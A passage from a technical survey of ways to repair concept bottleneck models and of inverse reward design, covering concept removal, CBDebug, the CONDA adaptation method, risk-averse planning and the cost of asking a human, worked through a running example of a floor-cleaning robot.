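Removal alone made every word-based model worse. Those models used only about 10 to 30 concepts, and Enouen and Galhotra suspect that background concepts had taken the place of useful ones. After ordinary retraining, the models used the background again through other concepts. One bird model, for example, replaced the deleted land concepts with "bamboo".

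CBDebug did better in every row, but its results on word-based birds varied by about 16 points between sessions, and its gain on hair colour came with a fall in average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%. Two users deciding what to remove agreed on 98% of the patches for birds but only 51% of the words. The language model did about as well as the students, perhaps because telling a bird from its background takes only general knowledge, whereas deciding whether a damp floor counts as wet would require knowing how the manager uses the word.

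For the cleaning robot, adding cues could supply the picture that the manager never took, a dry floor with a yellow sign. If she marks "yellow sign" as unwanted, CBDebug can blend signs into pictures of dry floor and keep the label "dry", so the rule that a sign means wet floor no longer fits the data. This requires "yellow sign" to be a separate concept from which the model infers wet floor. If the sign detector is itself named "wet floor", she has no sign concept to mark, and removing the faulty concept would delete the word she wants to teach.

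Zhang and colleagues choose which concepts to drop without asking anyone. They measure how much each concept's score changes when they corrupt an image, keep the most stable concepts, and retrain the final classifier. Accuracy on corrupted images rose by 0.7 to 1.3 points on a general collection of photographs and by 1.8 to 9.5 points on birds. Keeping the same number of randomly chosen concepts never helped. In the model whose concepts came from image crops, the most stable ones were large, sharp crops of whole objects, so the method would probably keep a concept such as a big yellow sign.

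### Adapting to new surroundings without labels

Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, try to repair a CBM after its surroundings change, using only unlabelled images from the new place. Their method, CONDA, starts from a large pretrained model such as CLIP. Two classifiers built on that model guess the class of each new image, and CONDA keeps the more confident guess. It then makes three changes:

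1. It adjusts the concepts so that their scores for each guessed class resemble the scores for that class in training.
2. It refits the final classifier to the guesses.
3. It adds a few new concepts to capture what the old ones miss.

The table shows average accuracy for one type of CBM in the new surroundings. The last column gives an upper limit, which the researchers found by replacing the guesses with the correct labels.

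| New images | No adaptation | CONDA | CONDA with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds with changed backgrounds | 32.0% | 60.7% | 95.4% |
| Cats and dogs in new settings | 84.5% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Corrupted photographs, 100 classes | 51.5% | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 89.7% | 91.2% | 94.8% |

The gap between the last two columns comes mostly from having no labels. Bad guesses can also lower accuracy. When Choi and colleagues added heavy noise to the cat and dog images, CONDA's first two steps reduced accuracy from 89.0% to 67.6%, and accuracy on the worse of the two classes from 85.0% to 39.8%.

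Choi and colleagues use two measures of success, but both are accuracies on the final answer, which can improve without the concepts' meaning being repaired. In the bird test, land concepts began to count towards "waterbird" after adaptation, because waterbirds now appeared over land. Choi and colleagues present this as a sensible adjustment to the new data, and it does raise accuracy there. However, the model still classifies birds by their background and would need adjusting again if the backgrounds changed back. The new concepts are more encouraging, since automatic captions matched three of the five to feathers, wings and beak.

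The first step could even leave a concept with a false name. Suppose the robot infers wet floor from a "yellow sign" concept and moves to the night shift, where the pretrained model correctly guesses that puddles without signs are wet. CONDA could then adjust "yellow sign" until it responds to puddles. The robot would stop at the water, which may be all the manager needs for now, but the name would mislead anyone who read the robot's explanation or reused the concept. CONDA also learns what counts as "wet floor" from the pretrained model's guesses, so it can restore the user's meaning only where that model shares it. If the model doesn't count oil as wet, adaptation will teach the robot to drive through it.

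He et al. (2025), in *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, described adaptation that keeps concept predictions faithful as still unexplored. *Tree of Concepts* (2026), on clinical data, takes a safer approach that keeps the concepts' definitions fixed and updates only the part that maps them to outcomes. This preserves what the words mean, but it can't correct a detector that has learned the wrong thing.

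### Acting cautiously where no label applies

The other repairs try to correct the classifier. A robot could instead treat its instructions as incomplete and act cautiously in situations they don't cover. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She writes a reward that works well on maps of dirt and grass, but then the robot encounters lava, which she never considered.

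A robot that takes the reward literally will use whatever value it happens to give lava. Inverse reward design treats the written reward *w̃* as evidence about the true reward *w*\*, in light of the maps she had in mind:

P(*w̃* | *w*\*) ∝ exp(*β* × value, under *w*\*, of the behaviour that *w̃* produces on the training maps),

where *β* expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. No training map contains lava, so a true reward that makes lava disastrous explains her choice exactly as well as one that makes it harmless. The robot ends up fairly sure about grass and unsure about lava. It then plans for the worst case, choosing the route with the highest total when each step counts at its lowest value under any plausible reward. If a detour costs 10 under every reward, and crossing lava might cost 0 or 100, it takes the detour.

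In simulation, this robot mostly avoided lava on maps where 5% of the squares contained it. It also did so without a lava detector, when it received only 50 raw measurements per square, provided that the reward was a function of those measurements. Every method did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier has to put lava into one of those categories, and there is a good chance it will label at least one lava square a target. The cleaning robot has the same problem, because a sign detector classifies an unsigned puddle as ordinary dry floor, so the planner gets no evidence of anything unusual.

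Keeping more than one cue helps. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings on every training square, but one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The robot couldn't tell which sensor the designer had meant it to rely on, so it went to a target that both sensors identified as one. A cleaning robot with separate readings for water and signs could likewise avoid any floor where they conflict.

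### What caution costs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) found that a cautious planner, while still unsure, took very safe routes that earned much less reward. Both papers suggest asking the designer questions to address this, though doing so also has drawbacks.

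Suppose the manager loses 100 if the robot drives through a wet place, 5 if it avoids a dry one, and 2 if she has to answer a question. If the robot thinks a place is wet with probability *p*, her average loss is 100*p* if it crosses and 5(1 − *p*) if it avoids the place. If she always answers correctly, the robot should cross when *p* is below 2%, avoid the place when *p* is above 60%, and ask in between. If it can't ask, it should avoid any place with *p* above about 5%.

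Now suppose it meets 200 unfamiliar places in a month, and 10 of them are wet.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross everything | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Avoid everything | 0 | 950 | 0 | 950 |
| Ask about everything, answers always right | 0 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Ask about everything, 10% of answers wrong | 100 | 95 | 400 | 595 |

Avoiding everything new is hardly better than crossing it all. Asking leads to much smaller losses, but a manager who receives 200 questions a month may begin to answer carelessly. If 10% of her answers are wrong, asking about a place with a 20% chance of being wet leads to an average loss of 4.4, compared with 4 for avoiding it.

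*Measuring What Matters* (2026) found that requesting more answers can make a system less accurate. In one test on a decision-support task, a CBM could request the correct values of concepts it was uncertain about. With perfect answers, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 91.8% after at most one request per case and hardly changed with more. With an expert's answers, it rose to 88.6% after at most one request but fell to 86.0% when the CBM requested values for all the uncertain concepts. A language model's answers lowered accuracy slightly, however many the CBM requested. The choice of concept also matters. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built a version of MixCEM that learns which concept's value to request, and it improved faster than one that made requests in random order, including on unfamiliar images.

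The manager's robot could avoid most of the questions by sorting the 200 places into ten kinds and asking about one place of each kind. If the kinds match the distinctions she makes, the month costs 20. But a robot that sorts places by their signs and tiles may put unsigned puddles in the same groups as dry floor. If it happens to ask about a dry place in every group and applies her answer to the rest, it will drive through all ten wet places, and the month will cost 1,020.
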